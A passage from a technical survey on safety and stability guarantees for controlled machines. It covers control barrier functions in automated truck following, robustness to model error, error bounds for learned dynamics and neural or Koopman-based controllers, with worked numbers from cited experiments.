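dh/dt ≥ −αh

for some positive constant α. The distance to spare may shrink, but more slowly the less of it remains, and at h = 0 it cannot shrink at all. The survey *Control Barrier Functions* (2019) compares the role of these functions in safety to that of Lyapunov functions in proving that a system reaches its goal.

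A safety filter applies this inequality to the commands of another controller, which may be designed only for comfort or fuel economy. The filter passes any command that satisfies the inequality and replaces any other with the nearest one that does. Suppose for now that the computer sets the truck's speed v directly, and let v_L be the speed of the car ahead. Then dh/dt = v_L − v, and the filter limits v to v_L + αh. With α = 0.5 per second, a truck with 20 metres to spare may close in at up to 10 m/s, and one with 2 metres to spare at up to 1 m/s.

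A larger α lets the truck follow more freely but makes it brake later and harder. At the filter's limit, the truck must decelerate at α²h. With 20 metres to spare, that is 5 m/s² for α = 0.5 but 20 m/s² for α = 1, far more than a truck's brakes can deliver.

### One metre too close

Now suppose that the truck may drive up to 0.5 m/s faster than commanded. Alan, He and colleagues (2022), in *Experimental Validation of a Safe Controller Integration Scheme for Connected Automated Trucks*, report speed errors of up to this size on Interstate 75, which they attribute to air drag. (Unmodelled drag slows a truck down, so that error was probably on the safe side.) With ε = 0.5 m/s, the filter guarantees only

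dh/dt ≥ −αh − ε.

Let s = h + ε/α. Since s changes at the same rate as h, the inequality becomes ds/dt ≥ −αs, so s can't become negative if it starts at zero or above. From any safe start, therefore,

h ≥ −ε/α,

which is −1 metre for α = 0.5. A truck that starts with nothing to spare and always drives 0.5 m/s too fast is 0.63 metres too close after two seconds and approaches 1 metre, so for a persistent error the bound is exact.

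The bound depends on how the filter acts outside the safe set, where h is negative. There −αh is positive, so the filter makes the truck drop back. A rule that only stopped h from falling at exactly h = 0 would also keep the model safe, but it would not bring back a truck that an error had pushed too close. *Robustness of Control Barrier Functions for Safety Critical Control* (Xu, Tabuada and colleagues, 2016) is an early study of this kind of robustness to errors in the rule of motion.

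Unlike the Lyapunov certificates for the pendulum, this proof applies however large the error is. A larger error only moves the guaranteed boundary. Whether the new boundary is acceptable depends on the physical situation. An error of 5 m/s would move it the full 10 metres, to the car's bumper.

### Input-to-state safety

Kolathaya and Ames (2018), in *Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions*, make this gradual loss of safety into a definition. A set is input-to-state safe if there is a class K function γ such that the larger set

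h + γ(sup|d|) ≥ 0

is invariant under a disturbance d at the actuator. For the truck above, γ(r) = r/α. Input-to-state stability limits how far a disturbance can keep the state from rest, and input-to-state safety limits how far it can push the state out of the safe set.

A controller that is safe without disturbances need not have this property. Kolathaya and Ames give the example

dx/dt = −x + x²u, with safe set x ≤ 2.

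Without a disturbance, the control u = 0 keeps x below 2. At x = 2, the pull toward zero is 2 and a disturbance d pushes outward with 4d, so a constant d above 0.5 drives the state past 2. With d = 1, the state goes from 2 to infinity in 0.69 seconds.

Their remedy adapts Sontag's for actuator errors by adding b to the control, where b is the rate at which one unit of control changes h, here −x². As in Sontag's case, the disturbance can then lower the rate of change of h by at most d²/4, which guarantees x ≤ 2 + d²/4, or 2.25 for d = 1. This guarantee is cautious, because the corrected system stays within the original limit of 2 for every d up to 4.5.

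### Two ways to add margin

A real truck's computer commands acceleration, so a safe distance must depend on speed. *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles* (Alan, Taylor and colleagues, 2022) uses h = D − ρ(v, v_L), where the required distance ρ is 2 metres at a standstill and 21.5 metres when both vehicles travel at 16 m/s (58 km/h). At that speed, 1 m/s² of extra acceleration lowers dh/dt by 1.58 m/s, so b = −1.58 seconds. Let δ be the largest difference between the commanded and actual acceleration.

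A robust barrier subtracts the worst case in advance. The filter requires the model to satisfy

dh/dt ≥ −αh + |b|δ,

and the true system then satisfies dh/dt ≥ −αh, so the original safe set stays invariant. The cost is that the truck always leaves room for the largest error, even when the error is zero. With the truck's settings, α = 0.1 per second and δ = 4.5 m/s², steady driving at 16 m/s requires h = |b|δ/α = 71 metres. The truck would follow at 93 metres, while its ordinary controller aims for 25. Raising α to 1 would reduce the 93 metres to 29, but the truck would then brake later.

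The second remedy accepts a somewhat larger set and controls its size. The filter requires

dh/dt ≥ −αh + b²/p

on the model, where p is a positive number that the designer chooses. The true system then satisfies h ≥ −pδ²/(4α). A small p keeps the guaranteed set close to the original one but again makes the truck hang back. For p = 0.8, the steady following distance grows by about 28 metres, and the guarantee still permits h = −40.5 metres.

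Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2021), in *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions*, let p depend on h:

p(h) = p₀e^(λh), with λ > 0.

When the truck has plenty of room, p is large and the extra term b²/p nearly disappears. As the truck approaches the boundary and then leaves the safe set, p shrinks and the term grows. The lowest guaranteed h solves h = −p(h)δ²/(4α). With p₀ = 0.5 and λ = 0.4, it is −4.4 metres, a shortfall roughly a tenth of that for constant p = 0.8.

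In a detailed truck simulation, the vehicle ahead braked from 15 m/s to a stop, at up to 8 m/s². A constant p of 2.5 let h become negative. A constant p of 1.5 prevented this but left a gap in steady driving so large that other cars would be likely to cut into it. The tunable version kept h positive without the large gap.

### The truck experiments

The 2022 experiments used an International ProStar+, a truck in the heaviest US weight class, without a trailer. The truck received the position, speed and acceleration of the vehicle ahead by radio. To make the runs comparable, Alan and colleagues sent it the same recording of a hard stop from 16 m/s each time, while a real car imitated the recorded motion.

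In simulation on the simple model, the ordinary controller let h become negative and the safety filter did not. On the real truck, h became negative with both. In the model, the truck accelerates exactly as commanded, but the real engine and brakes responded late, and the actual acceleration differed from the command by up to about 4 m/s². Alan and colleagues added the measured difference to the simulation, which then reproduced both failures. They set δ to 4.5 m/s², slightly above the measured maximum, and tested nine settings of the extra term with three runs each. Five settings kept h positive. The table shows six of the nine, with all distances in metres.

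| Setting | Guaranteed lowest h | Measured lowest h | Extra following distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant, p = 0.8 | −40.5 | 22.1 | 25.4 |
| Constant, p = 4 | −202.5 | 1.0 | 4.7 |
| Constant, p = 5 | −253.1 | −0.5 | 3.5 |
| Tunable, p₀ = 0.8, λ = 0.25 | −7.0 | 0.8 | 4.3 |
| Tunable, p₀ = 0.5, λ = 0.4 | −4.4 | 0.4 | 4.7 |
| Tunable, p₀ = 0.5, λ = 0.5 | −3.8 | −1.3 | 2.2 |

The truck drove almost identically under the second and fourth settings, although their guarantees differ by a factor of nearly 30. The setting with the strongest guarantee had the lowest measured h. The guarantee depends mainly on how hard the filter brakes outside the safe set, while the result of a single hard stop depends heavily on how much room the truck had when the stop began.

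Much of the gap between guarantee and measurement comes from how long the error lasts. The proof allows the truck to indefinitely accelerate 4.5 m/s² more than commanded, as if it had almost no brakes, but the real lag was brief. The formula also allows for values of b that the truck never has. For speeds up to 20 m/s, |b| lies between 0.5 and 2.3 seconds, and using this range would tighten the 4.4-metre bound in the table to about 3.4 metres.

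Even the best of these guarantees does not rule out a collision, because it allows a shortfall of 3.8 metres and the required distance at a standstill is only 2 metres. In 2021, Alan and colleagues suggested starting from a smaller safe set, so that the enlarged one still fits inside the original. For this truck, that would mean adding about 4 metres to the required distance.

The value of δ is uncertain because it comes from one braking scenario and the error depends on earlier commands, as it does with Rohrs's plant. A lag produces an error about as large as the latest sudden change in the command, so if a filter brakes more sharply, the error could exceed the bound measured with a gentler filter.

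A filter need not reduce performance much. Alan and colleagues later tested a fuel-saving controller on a test track with the same model of truck. When the controller ignored traffic, it used 23% less energy than a standard following controller. With a filter that switched to the following controller when necessary, the saving was still 18%. The distance to the vehicle ahead stayed above zero in these runs, though that is a weaker test than keeping h positive.

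### When the brakes reach their limit

The guarantees above assume that the truck can carry out any command. Suppose both vehicles travel at 16 m/s with h = 0, and the one ahead brakes at 10 m/s², the hardest braking the design allows for. The plain filter commands a deceleration of 5.3 m/s², the tunable filter with p₀ = 0.5 commands 8.5, and the robust barrier commands 9.8. The truck's braking was limited to 6 m/s² in the 2021 simulations and to 4 in the later track experiments. The filters with more margin therefore command more braking than the truck can deliver, and their guarantees no longer apply.

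The truck may still avoid a collision. If it brakes at 6 m/s² without delay, it stops 13 metres behind the other vehicle, and at 4 m/s² it stops 2.3 metres behind. A half-second lag would use up another 8 metres, enough to cause a collision at 4 m/s² but not at 6 m/s². So extra margin near the boundary is of limited use if the truck needs most of its braking power just to follow the model.

Fikri (2026), in *Robust Safety Filtering for Input-Constrained Underactuated Linear Systems*, gives an exact test for this situation. Each safety requirement, after allowing for the error, restricts a single motor's command to a range, and so does the motor's limit. If these ranges overlap, the filter picks the command in the overlap nearest to the desired one. If they don't, no command within the motor's limit satisfies every safety requirement. The test matters most for machines with few motors, such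 as a two-wheeled balancing robot that must limit its tilt and its position with the same torque.

Fikri simulated such a robot with a torque limit of 1.18 N·m under all 16 combinations of extreme model errors. A safe command always existed, but the reserve fell as low as 0.0073 N·m, or 0.6% of the limit. The warning comes only when the ranges stop overlapping, which may be too late to act. Fikri therefore also derived a condition that a designer can check in advance over a whole region of states.

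### Delays, sampling and wrong measurements

A computer updates its commands at intervals, while the proofs assume that it responds continuously. For the truck that controls its speed directly, if the vehicle ahead keeps a constant speed, holding each command for Δ seconds multiplies h by 1 − αΔ per update. With α = 0.5, h therefore stays non-negative for any interval up to 2 seconds. But if the vehicle ahead brakes at 10 m/s² and radio messages arrive ten times a second, its speed changes by 1 m/s between messages. Treated as a lasting error, that change would lower h by up to 2 metres.

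A pure delay leaves less room for error. If the truck acts on a value of h that is τ seconds old, then dh/dt = −αh(t − τ), and h overshoots zero whenever ατ exceeds 1/e, about 0.37. For α = 0.5, the limit on τ is 0.74 seconds. With a delay of 1 second, a truck that starts with 20 metres to spare comes 0.8 metres too close, even though the rest of the model is exact.

Measurement errors shift the boundary that the filter enforces. If a sensor overstates the distance by 1 metre, the truck may come 1 metre too close, whatever the value of α. *Learning-Based Measurement-Robust Control Barrier Functions for Obstacle Avoidance under State Estimation Error* (Rober, Jia and How, 2026) first adds a worst-case search over possible states to the filter, then trains a neural network to replace the search. The network is faster and less cautious than the search and was about as safe in tests, though the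 tests do not prove that it is safe. With the network, a four-legged Unitree Go2 robot crossed an obstacle field despite position errors that caused collisions under a standard filter.

### Estimating the error while driving

With a fixed worst-case bound, a truck on a flat road must keep the safety margin it would need on the steepest hill it may meet. *Robust safety design for strict-feedback nonlinear systems via observer-based linear time varying* (2025) uses a disturbance observer, which estimates the current error from measurements, to avoid this excess caution. Alan, Molnar and colleagues had worked out the method for a simulated truck on a road of unknown slope in *Disturbance Observers for Robust Safety-critical Control with Control Barrier Functions* (2022).

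The road rises and falls every 20 seconds, with slopes of up to 10 degrees, and the barrier function is h = D − 5 − 2v with α = 0.25. On the steepest descent, gravity lowers dh/dt by 3.3 m/s. A plain filter lets h fall to about −8 metres on this road. If the steepest descent never ended, the bound on the violation would be ε/α = 13 metres. A robust barrier would prevent the violation by keeping the truck about 13 metres farther back.

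The observer compares the measured change in h with the change the model predicts, and moves its estimate toward the difference at a rate k. If the true effect of the error changes by at most r per second, the estimate is eventually wrong by at most r/k. Here r is about 1.08 m/s per second, so setting k = 1.08 reduces the unknown part from 3.3 to 1 m/s. The filter corrects for the estimate and keeps a margin only for the remainder, which takes 4 metres instead of 13.

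A faster observer would reduce the remainder further, but actuator delay limits how fast the observer can be. With a delay of 0.8 seconds, Alan and colleagues use k = 0.55, for which the remainder is almost 2 m/s. A linear calculation limits k to about 0.82 at this delay, so the remainder can't fall below about 1.3 m/s. With a delay of 3.2 seconds, no choice of α and k is stable. The estimate also needs time to settle, and in their simulation with real road data the truck has to start with 10.1 metres to spare. The truck then keeps h positive even when the vehicle ahead brakes hard on a steep descent, although the safety theorem does not cover the delay.

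Fikri's filter also uses an observer, and it computes a certified limit on the estimate's error as it runs. In the long run this limit is at most

ω/k + κw,

where ω is the fastest rate at which the outside disturbance can change, w bounds the model error, and κ measures how much of the model error the observer mistakes for a disturbance. A faster observer shrinks the first term but leaves the second unchanged. Fikri's guarantees do not extend to sampling effects or measurement noise in general, or to a motor whose strength differs from the model, so they would not directly cover the error that made the truck's first filter fail.

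## Dynamics learned from data: where the error bound comes from

The truck's error bound came from a single braking scenario, and another scenario might have produced a larger error. Measurements show the error only at the states the system visited, but a certificate requires a bound at every state it covers. To derive such a bound from measurements, an engineer has to assume something about how the error behaves between measurements or in future runs.

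### Samples and a Lipschitz constant

The most direct assumption limits how fast the error can change. Suppose the model exactly matches the true system at every sample, and the error has a Lipschitz constant of 5. The error at distance r from a sample is then at most 5r. If the certificate tolerates an error of 0.1, every state must lie within 0.02 of a sample. On a line of length 1, 25 samples spaced 0.04 apart are enough. A unit square needs 25² = 625, and a six-dimensional unit cube needs 25⁶, or about 244 million.

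Distance in these counts is the largest difference in any coordinate. With ordinary straight-line distance, the corners of a grid cell are farther from its centre, and the six-dimensional cube needs about 57 billion samples. Noise raises the count further. If each measurement may be off by 0.05, the error at a sample can already be half of what is allowed, so the spacing has to halve and the cube needs 64 times as many samples.

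*Formally Verified Neural Lyapunov Function for Incremental Input-to-State Stability of Unknown Systems* (Basu, Dey and Jagtap, 2025) applies the same reasoning directly to the Lyapunov inequalities, without fitting a model. Each inequality is written as an expression that must not be positive, and a neural network V is trained until the expressions are negative at every sample. If an expression has Lipschitz constant L and every state and input is within r of a sample, its value at any point is at most Lr above its value at the nearest sample. In an example with one state variable, the largest sampled value is −0.0008, L is 4.264 and r is 0.000177. Lr is then 0.00075, so the expression is at most −0.00005 everywhere, which is a small margin. Covering even the short range of states in this example, from 0 to 0.5, takes more than 1,400 samples.

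L depends on the Lipschitz constant of the unknown system, which Basu and colleagues estimate by extrapolating from the data. Such an estimate can be too low. In their second example, an electric motor with two state variables, they use a constant of 0.048. But their equations for the motor multiply each variable by about 0.9 at every step, so the true constant is 0.9. With 0.048, the check passes with a value of −0.004. With 0.9, L rises from about 1.5 to 2.7 and the check fails with a value of about +0.0007. The published figures therefore don't prove the property that Basu and colleagues set out to prove, although the motor does have it, since the distance between any two of its trajectories under the same input shrinks by a tenth at each step.

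### Gaussian processes

A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions. Its kernel specifies how strongly the function's values at two states are correlated. The correlation is usually almost perfect for nearby states and close to zero for distant ones. From the measurements, we can compute a best estimate μ(x) and a standard deviation s(x) at every state x. The error bound is a multiple of s(x), which is small near the data and large far from it.

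This approach can need far fewer samples than one based on a Lipschitz constant. With exact measurements and the common kernel exp(−r²/2), where r is the distance between two states, the standard deviation at a state 0.1 away from the only sample is about 0.1. A second sample 0.1 away on the opposite side lowers it to 0.007, because this kernel describes very smooth functions, which can deviate very little between two points this close. The second sample would not improve a Lipschitz bound at this state.

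The difficult part is choosing the multiplier. If the true function were a random draw from the Gaussian process, two standard deviations would cover it at any one state about 95% of the time. But a certificate needs the bound to hold at all states at once, and a robot's rule of motion is one fixed function. Sangeerth, Ghosh and Jagtap (2026), in *Incremental Input-to-State Stabilization of Partially Unknown Control-Affine Systems Within Prescribed Safe Sets*, use the multiplier

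B + √(ln det(I + K/ρ²) + 2 ln(1/p)),

where K contains the kernel's values for all pairs of samples, ρ² is the variance of the measurement noise, and p is the probability of failure that the designer accepts. For p = 0.001, the square root is at least 3.7 even before any data arrive. B is an upper limit on the function's norm in the kernel's reproducing kernel Hilbert space (RKHS), a number that measures how large and how wiggly the function is by the kernel's standards. The formula is valid if the kernel suits the function, the noise is Gaussian and independent between measurements, and B is correct.

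In *Safe Model-based Reinforcement Learning with Stability Guarantees*, Berkenkamp, Schoellig and colleagues (2017) used such a bound to improve a controller for an inverted pendulum without letting the pendulum fall. They check the discrete-time Lyapunov inequality with the multiple of s(x) as ε. A computer can check this only at grid points, so they require an additional decrease in V to cover the states in between. If V and the dynamics have Lipschitz constants of 1 and the controller has one of 5, the additional decrease is 7 times the largest distance from a state to its nearest grid point.

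Near rest, V is smaller than this additional decrease, so the check cannot succeed there. Berkenkamp and colleagues therefore assume that the initial controller is stable in a small region around rest. Their algorithm then measures the system at informative states and control values for which the inequality guarantees that the system stays in the proved region. As the data accumulate, s(x) shrinks, the inequality holds at more states and the region grows. In an illustrative run, the algorithm reached the largest safe region after 30 measurements. In the pendulum simulation, it improved a neural-network controller without the pendulum ever falling.

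Grid points require computing time instead of experiments, but their number also grows exponentially with the number of state variables. The stability theorem assumes that the designer has a valid multiplier.

### Does anyone use the right multiplier?

SafeOpt, a family of algorithms that tune a controller by testing settings on the real machine, relies on the same kind of bound. It tests a setting only if the lower end of its predicted performance range is above a safety threshold. Fiedler, Menn and Trimpe (2025), in *Safety in safe Bayesian optimization and its ramifications for control*, report that every earlier implementation they know of replaces the proved multiplier with a rule of thumb, usually the constant 2, and so loses its guarantee.

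The loss also shows up in tests. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024), the longer paper behind this criticism, tried the rule of thumb on 100 randomly generated functions with an RKHS norm of 10. Some functions left their predicted range, and SafeOpt tested unsafe settings. The formula above gives a multiplier of more than 10 for functions with this norm.

Even the proper formula needs B, a limit on the RKHS norm. An engineer may know the top speed of a motor or the steepest slope of its response, but Fiedler and colleagues find no way to turn such knowledge into a valid B. In their experiments, the proper formula kept SafeOpt safe when B was valid, but an invalid B led to significant safety violations. They propose an algorithm that uses the Gaussian process only to find promising settings and relies on a Lipschitz constant and a limit on the noise to determine which ones are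 safe to try. Engineers can get a Lipschitz constant from physics or detailed simulation. Error bounds for learned dynamics need the same multiplier, so the difficulty of finding a valid B applies to them too.

Others have tried to estimate B from the data. *PACSBO* (2024) does this during the tuning, and notes that too high a value makes the algorithm overcautious while too low a value makes it unsafe. *Safe exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* (2025) points out that the fitted function tends to have a lower norm than the true one. The paper's algorithm therefore deliberately overestimates the norm, and the paper proves that the tuning is then safe with high probability. But no finite set of samples can rule out a narrow spike between them, so such a proof has to assume that functions with these spikes are unlikely. This assumption about the unknown function may be easier to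 defend than a guessed value of B.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction bounds the model error without assumptions about the function's shape. For example, an engineer runs the system 99 times from random starting states, records the largest model error in each run, and takes the 90th smallest of these values as the bound. If the next run comes from the same distribution, its largest error is at most this bound with a probability of at least 90%, because the new run is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 100.

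The guarantee covers a fraction of runs, each of limited duration, and higher confidence requires more runs. A 99.9% guarantee requires at least 999 runs. If the controller does not change, a Lyapunov or barrier proof that uses the error bound holds with the same probability. Using the new bound to change the controller causes a problem, because the changed controller visits different states and issues different commands, which changes the distribution of its errors.

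*Robust Conformal CBF and CLF Controllers via Iterative Policy Updates* (Mirzaeedodangeh, Shekhtman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which the added margin causes the failure. The model is dx/dt = u, but the true system is dx/dt = −(1 + x)u, which responds in the opposite direction. The state starts between 0 and 1 and must stay at or above zero. Every calibration run uses u = −0.3, so the true state rises and the run is safe. Over two seconds, the largest error stays below 1.34 in 90% of the runs.

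A barrier filter with α = 0.5 and a margin of 1.34 now requires u to be at least 1.34 − 0.5x, because in the model a positive control pushes the state away from the boundary. On the true system, a positive control pushes the state toward the boundary, and every run becomes unsafe within 0.64 seconds. The errors are now at least 2.5 in every run, nearly twice the margin. Without the margin, the filter could have weakened the original command of −0.3 but not made it positive, and the system would have stayed safe. A model with the wrong sign is an extreme case, but nothing in the calibration data contradicted the 90% guarantee.

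Mirzaeedodangeh and colleagues propose to change the margin in steps and collect new runs after each one. Suppose that changing the margin by one unit changes the largest error in a run by at most κ units. If the current margin is r and the new runs give a conformal bound of q, the next margin r′ must satisfy

r′ ≥ q + κ|r′ − r|.

For r = 1, q = 1.2 and κ = 0.25, the smallest sufficient margin is about 1.27. The steps provably settle close to a final value if κ is below 1/3 and the sampling errors remain bounded. In the example with the wrong sign, each unit added to the margin of 1.34 raises the error by at least two units, so increasing the margin never makes it large enough to cover the error.

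Calculating κ requires Lipschitz constants for the true system, the model and the controller, and κ grows exponentially with the duration of a run. Part of κ can also be estimated from data, but this lowers the confidence level somewhat. So once the controller depends on the bound, the analysis again needs the Lipschitz assumption that conformal prediction seemed to avoid.

Another approach reweights the old runs by how likely they would be under the new controller. *Conformal Policy Control* (2026) notes that these weights are hard to calculate for systems with many variables, which has limited practical use. Its method starts from a controller known to be safe and limits how far the new controller's distribution may depart from the old one.

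| Source of the bound | What one has to assume | What the bound covers |
|---|---|---|
| Samples and a Lipschitz constant | largest slope of the error, largest noise | every state in the region, with certainty |
| Gaussian process | kernel, type of noise, norm limit B | every state in the region, with a chosen probability |
| Conformal prediction | future runs resemble the calibration runs | a chosen fraction of runs, for a limited time |

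Some learning methods provide no error bound. According to an overview by Schoellig and colleagues, reinforcement learning without a model of the dynamics does not treat errors explicitly and has no built-in guarantee of stability or safety.

### Incremental ISS

Sangeerth and colleagues use a Gaussian process to prove a property that compares two trajectories of the same system. Let x and x′ be the two states, v and v′ the input signals that drive them, and D a measure of distance. The system is incrementally ISS if

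D(x(t), x′(t)) ≤ β(D(x(0), x′(0)), t) + γ(sup|v − v′|),

with β of class KL and γ of class K∞. Ordinary ISS limits how far a trajectory is from rest. Incremental ISS limits how far apart two trajectories are, even if neither is near a rest point. Under the same input, they converge to each other. The property suits systems that have to follow a moving target.

A constant bound on model error usually lets us prove only that two trajectories converge to within a constant offset. Take dx/dt = −2x + e(x) + v, where e is the unknown error, and let two trajectories receive the same input v. The −2x term shrinks the gap between them at a rate of twice its size, but the difference e(x) − e(x′) may widen it. If we know only that |e| ≤ 0.5, this difference could be as large as 1, and we can prove only that the gap shrinks to 0.5. An earlier design by Sangeerth and others left an offset of this kind.

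But both trajectories obey the same error function e. If e has a Lipschitz constant of 0.8, the errors at x and x′ differ by at most 0.8|x − x′|, which vanishes as the trajectories meet. The gap between the trajectories therefore shrinks to zero, at a rate of at least 1.2 times its size. The bound helps here because it is proportional to the gap, just as the earlier proportional bounds helped establish convergence to rest.

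Trajectories that converge to each other can still end up away from where the designer wants them. For example, two balls in a tilted bowl of honey converge to each other, but both settle to one side of the point predicted by a model that leaves out the tilt.

### The Van der Pol oscillator

The main example of Sangeerth and colleagues is the Van der Pol oscillator, which circles a closed loop forever when left alone:

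dx₁/dt = x₂, dx₂/dt = 0.5(1 − x₁²)x₂ − x₁.

The controller must keep the state inside a five-lobed region around (1.5, 1), away from the oscillator's only rest point at the origin. Its design relies on 1,500 noisy measurements of the rates of change, without equations for the uncontrolled motion. The effect of the two controls on the two variables is known exactly, and together the controls can push the state in any direction. A real oscillator with one motor wouldn't allow this, since a motor can change the position only by changing the velocity.

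To combine safety with incremental ISS, Sangeerth and colleagues use the coordinates

z = (x − c)/h(x),

where c is the centre of the region and h is positive inside it and zero on its boundary. As the state approaches the boundary, z goes to infinity. A state with bounded z therefore stays in the region, and one calculation in z can cover both properties. The control law cancels the learned part of the motion and pulls z toward zero at a rate λ = 2. A small extra term counters the effect of the model error, which the new coordinates magnify near the boundary.

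The proof needs bounds from the Gaussian process on both the size of the error and its slope. The same multiplier gives both bounds because the derivative of a Gaussian process is also a Gaussian process. With the published settings, the safety condition can hold only if the error is below about 0.019, which is less than 1% of the uncontrolled rate of change at c. In the incremental condition, subtracting the worst-case allowances of 1.45 from the pull of 2 leaves 0.55. The proved bound on the distance between two trajectories under the same input therefore halves at least every 2.5 time units, with no remaining offset.

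Both properties hold with a probability of at least 0.998, the product of 0.999 for each of the two equations. This probability is over the noise in the training data, so the guarantee covers either every run from the region or none, depending on the noise in those measurements. A 99.8% conformal guarantee would instead allow about one run in 500 to fail.

The figure also depends on B, which Sangeerth and colleagues estimated from the simulation model, according to a footnote. They therefore used the equations that the method treats as unknown, which an engineer with a real machine could not do. They repeated the learning with 200 independent data sets, and the error never exceeded its limits. This puts the failure rate below about 1.5% with 95% confidence, but it accounts only for noise in the data, since every repetition used the same known oscillator.

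They compare the design with an earlier neural-network controller, also from Jagtap's group, using that paper's network structure and settings. The network took about 21 minutes to train, while the new design took 19 seconds in total. The network also kept both trajectories in the safe region, but it violated its own stability conditions on about a third of the test samples, so it had no certificate here. Its trajectories settled near a fixed point whatever the input, while the new controller followed a circular reference. Settings tuned for this oscillator might have improved the network's results.

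### Neural Lyapunov functions and their verification

Given an error bound, one must still find a V that decreases despite any error within it. Wei and colleagues start with a linear-quadratic regulator and its quadratic Lyapunov function, and train a neural network to reproduce each. They then adjust both networks to reduce penalties on sampled states where V is not positive or might not decrease under the worst allowed error. They require some margin because training covers only finitely many states. Two further penalties raise V along the edge of the operating region and make it more uniform there, so that a larger sublevel set fits inside.

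A trained network may still violate an inequality between the samples, so a separate program checks the whole region. It divides the region into boxes, evaluates the inequality at the centre of each box, and allows for the largest possible change between the centre and the edge. If the inequality might fail somewhere in a box, the program splits the box and tries again. The reasoning is the same as with samples and a Lipschitz constant, but the program evaluates known formulas, so it needs no experiments.

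A program can also calculate the slopes and curvatures of known formulas. If only a Lipschitz constant is available, the worst-case number of boxes grows like (1/δ)ⁿ for n state variables and a tolerance δ. A limit on the curvature reduces this to (1/δ)^(n/2), provided the function is smooth. For four variables and a tolerance of 0.001, the factor falls from a trillion to a million. Wei and colleagues build their networks from layers whose slope can't exceed a preset value, because this structure gives usable limits on the curvature.

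The table shows how long it took to verify that V decreases for two-layer networks, compared with dReal, a widely used general-purpose solver.

| System | State variables | Wei and colleagues, graphics processor | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inverted pendulum | 2 | 0.7 s | about 16 min, or over 1 h |
| Unicycle following a path | 2 | 1.9 s | 3.8 s |
| Third-order system | 3 | 1.3 s | about 2 min, or over 1 h |
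| Cart with a pole | 4 | 13 s | over 4 h |
| Quadrotor in a plane | 6 | 8.4 min | over 6 h |
| SCARA robot arm | 8 | 9.5 h | over 12 h |

Part of the new method's speed comes from its hardware, since dReal runs on an ordinary processor. On the same kind of processor, the new method still verified the cart in about a minute and a half, but it did not finish verifying the robot arm within 12 hours.

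For the pendulum, the verified invariant region covers 72% to 75% of the operating region, compared with 23% for the linear-quadratic regulator and 29% for an earlier neural method. The disturbance in this test is a torque of at most 0.4 N·m, while the motor can deliver 15 N·m. If the real motor were 3% weaker than modelled, the error at full torque would be 0.45 N·m, which exceeds the disturbance the certificate covers.

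As Wei and colleagues acknowledge, such a certificate is only as strong as its error bound: a strict bound gives certainty, and a Gaussian process gives a probability. They also show how to obtain a proportional bound. If the error is zero at rest and has Lipschitz constants Kₓ in the state and Kᵤ in the control, then

|d(x)| ≤ (Kₓ + Kᵤγ)|x|,

where γ here is the Lipschitz constant of the controller. A controller that reacts more sharply therefore increases the error that its own certificate has to tolerate, much as a larger conformal margin can.

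### From the learned model to the true system

A method that learns both the model and V makes two kinds of error. In *Dissimilarity-Based Markov Decision Processes for Stabilizing State Distributions*, Shen, Wang and colleagues (2026) prove a theorem about how the two add up. The state in their theorem is a list of numbers describing a probability distribution, such as the mean and spread of a robot's speed over many runs, but the argument works for any discrete-time system.

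Let F̂ be the learned rule of motion and F the true one. Let Û be the optimal cost computed from the learned model, and U the true optimal cost, which serves as the Lyapunov function. Suppose that Û falls by at least m(x) at each step of the learned model. Let Δ_U be the largest difference between Û and U, and Δ_f the largest difference between U(F(x)) and U(F̂(x)). Replacing F by F̂ costs at most Δ_f. Replacing U by Û costs at most Δ_U at the next state and again at the current one. Therefore

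U(F(x)) − U(x) ≤ −m(x) + Δ_f + 2Δ_U.

The term Δ_f plays the same role as Lε in the discrete-time inequality. The term 2Δ_U appears because the function checked in the proof is different from the one in its conclusion. If Û itself met the requirements for a Lyapunov function, a designer could use it on the true system and avoid this term.

U is guaranteed to decrease only where m(x) exceeds the sum of the error terms. If these terms are constant and nonzero, there is no such guarantee in a region around the target, as with the constant error bounds discussed earlier. If the controller acts on an estimate of the state, the sum includes another error term.

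The theorem assumes uniform bounds on both errors and an operating region that the system never leaves. Shen and colleagues say that these assumptions must be established separately for each learning method. They calculate the error terms for a linear system in an appendix. Their main experiments use HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, and the paper does not establish the certificate for the controllers learned in those experiments.

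## Koopman models: controllers stable on the model and unstable on the system

Models learned from data usually keep the system's own state variables. A Koopman model replaces them with a longer list of quantities, chosen so that the motion becomes nearly linear and linear design methods apply. A controller can provably stabilize this model but fail to stabilize the real system, even if the model predicts the system's next physical state perfectly.

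### Adding features to make the motion linear

Shang, Cortés and Zheng (2025), in *On the Exponential Stability of Koopman Model Predictive Control*, give an example where the idea works exactly:

x₁⁺ = 0.9x₁, x₂⁺ = 1.5x₂ − 5x₁² + u.

The x₁² term makes this system nonlinear. But x₁ shrinks by a factor of 0.9 at each step, so x₁² shrinks by a factor of 0.81. If we treat x₁² as a third variable, all three equations are linear. A linear-quadratic regulator designed for the three variables is also optimal for the original system, and brings it to rest from any initial state.

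A feature is any function of the state, such as x₁² or sin x₁. The Koopman operator, which Bernard Koopman studied in 1931, maps each feature to its value one step later. It is linear even when the system is not, but it acts on infinitely many features. A computer can only use a finite list of features, and the next value of a listed feature usually depends on features outside the list. *An overview of Koopman-based control* (Strässer, Worthmann and colleagues, 2025) surveys ways to bound the resulting error, which any proof about the true system must account for.

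For some systems, no finite list of features gives an exact model. A linear model responds to a small push in the same way everywhere, while a hanging pendulum swings back and an upright one falls. Abuduweili and Liu (2026) prove in *Making Koopman Control Guarantees Hold on Robots* that a pendulum has no exact finite model if the features include the physical state and the model is linear in the features and the control.

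Good features are hard to guess, so researchers often train a neural network, called an encoder, to compute them. The encoder maps the state x to a latent state z = Φ(x), which consists of x followed by the learned features. Training also fits matrices A and B so that z⁺ ≈ Az + Bu. The designer then computes a linear-quadratic regulator u = −Kz for this latent model.

### Two loops

The usual stability check runs the model on its own predictions:

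z⁺ = (A − BK)z.

The latent state goes to zero if every eigenvalue of M = A − BK is smaller than 1 in size. On the robot, a sensor measures the new physical state at every step and the encoder computes the features afresh. The controller therefore acts in a different loop:

x⁺ = f(x, −KΦ(x)),

where f is the true rule of motion. Let A₀ and B₀ be the true system's slopes at the target, with respect to the state and the control, and let J be the matrix of the encoder's slopes there. For small displacements, the second loop follows x⁺ = Sx with

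S = A₀ − B₀KJ.

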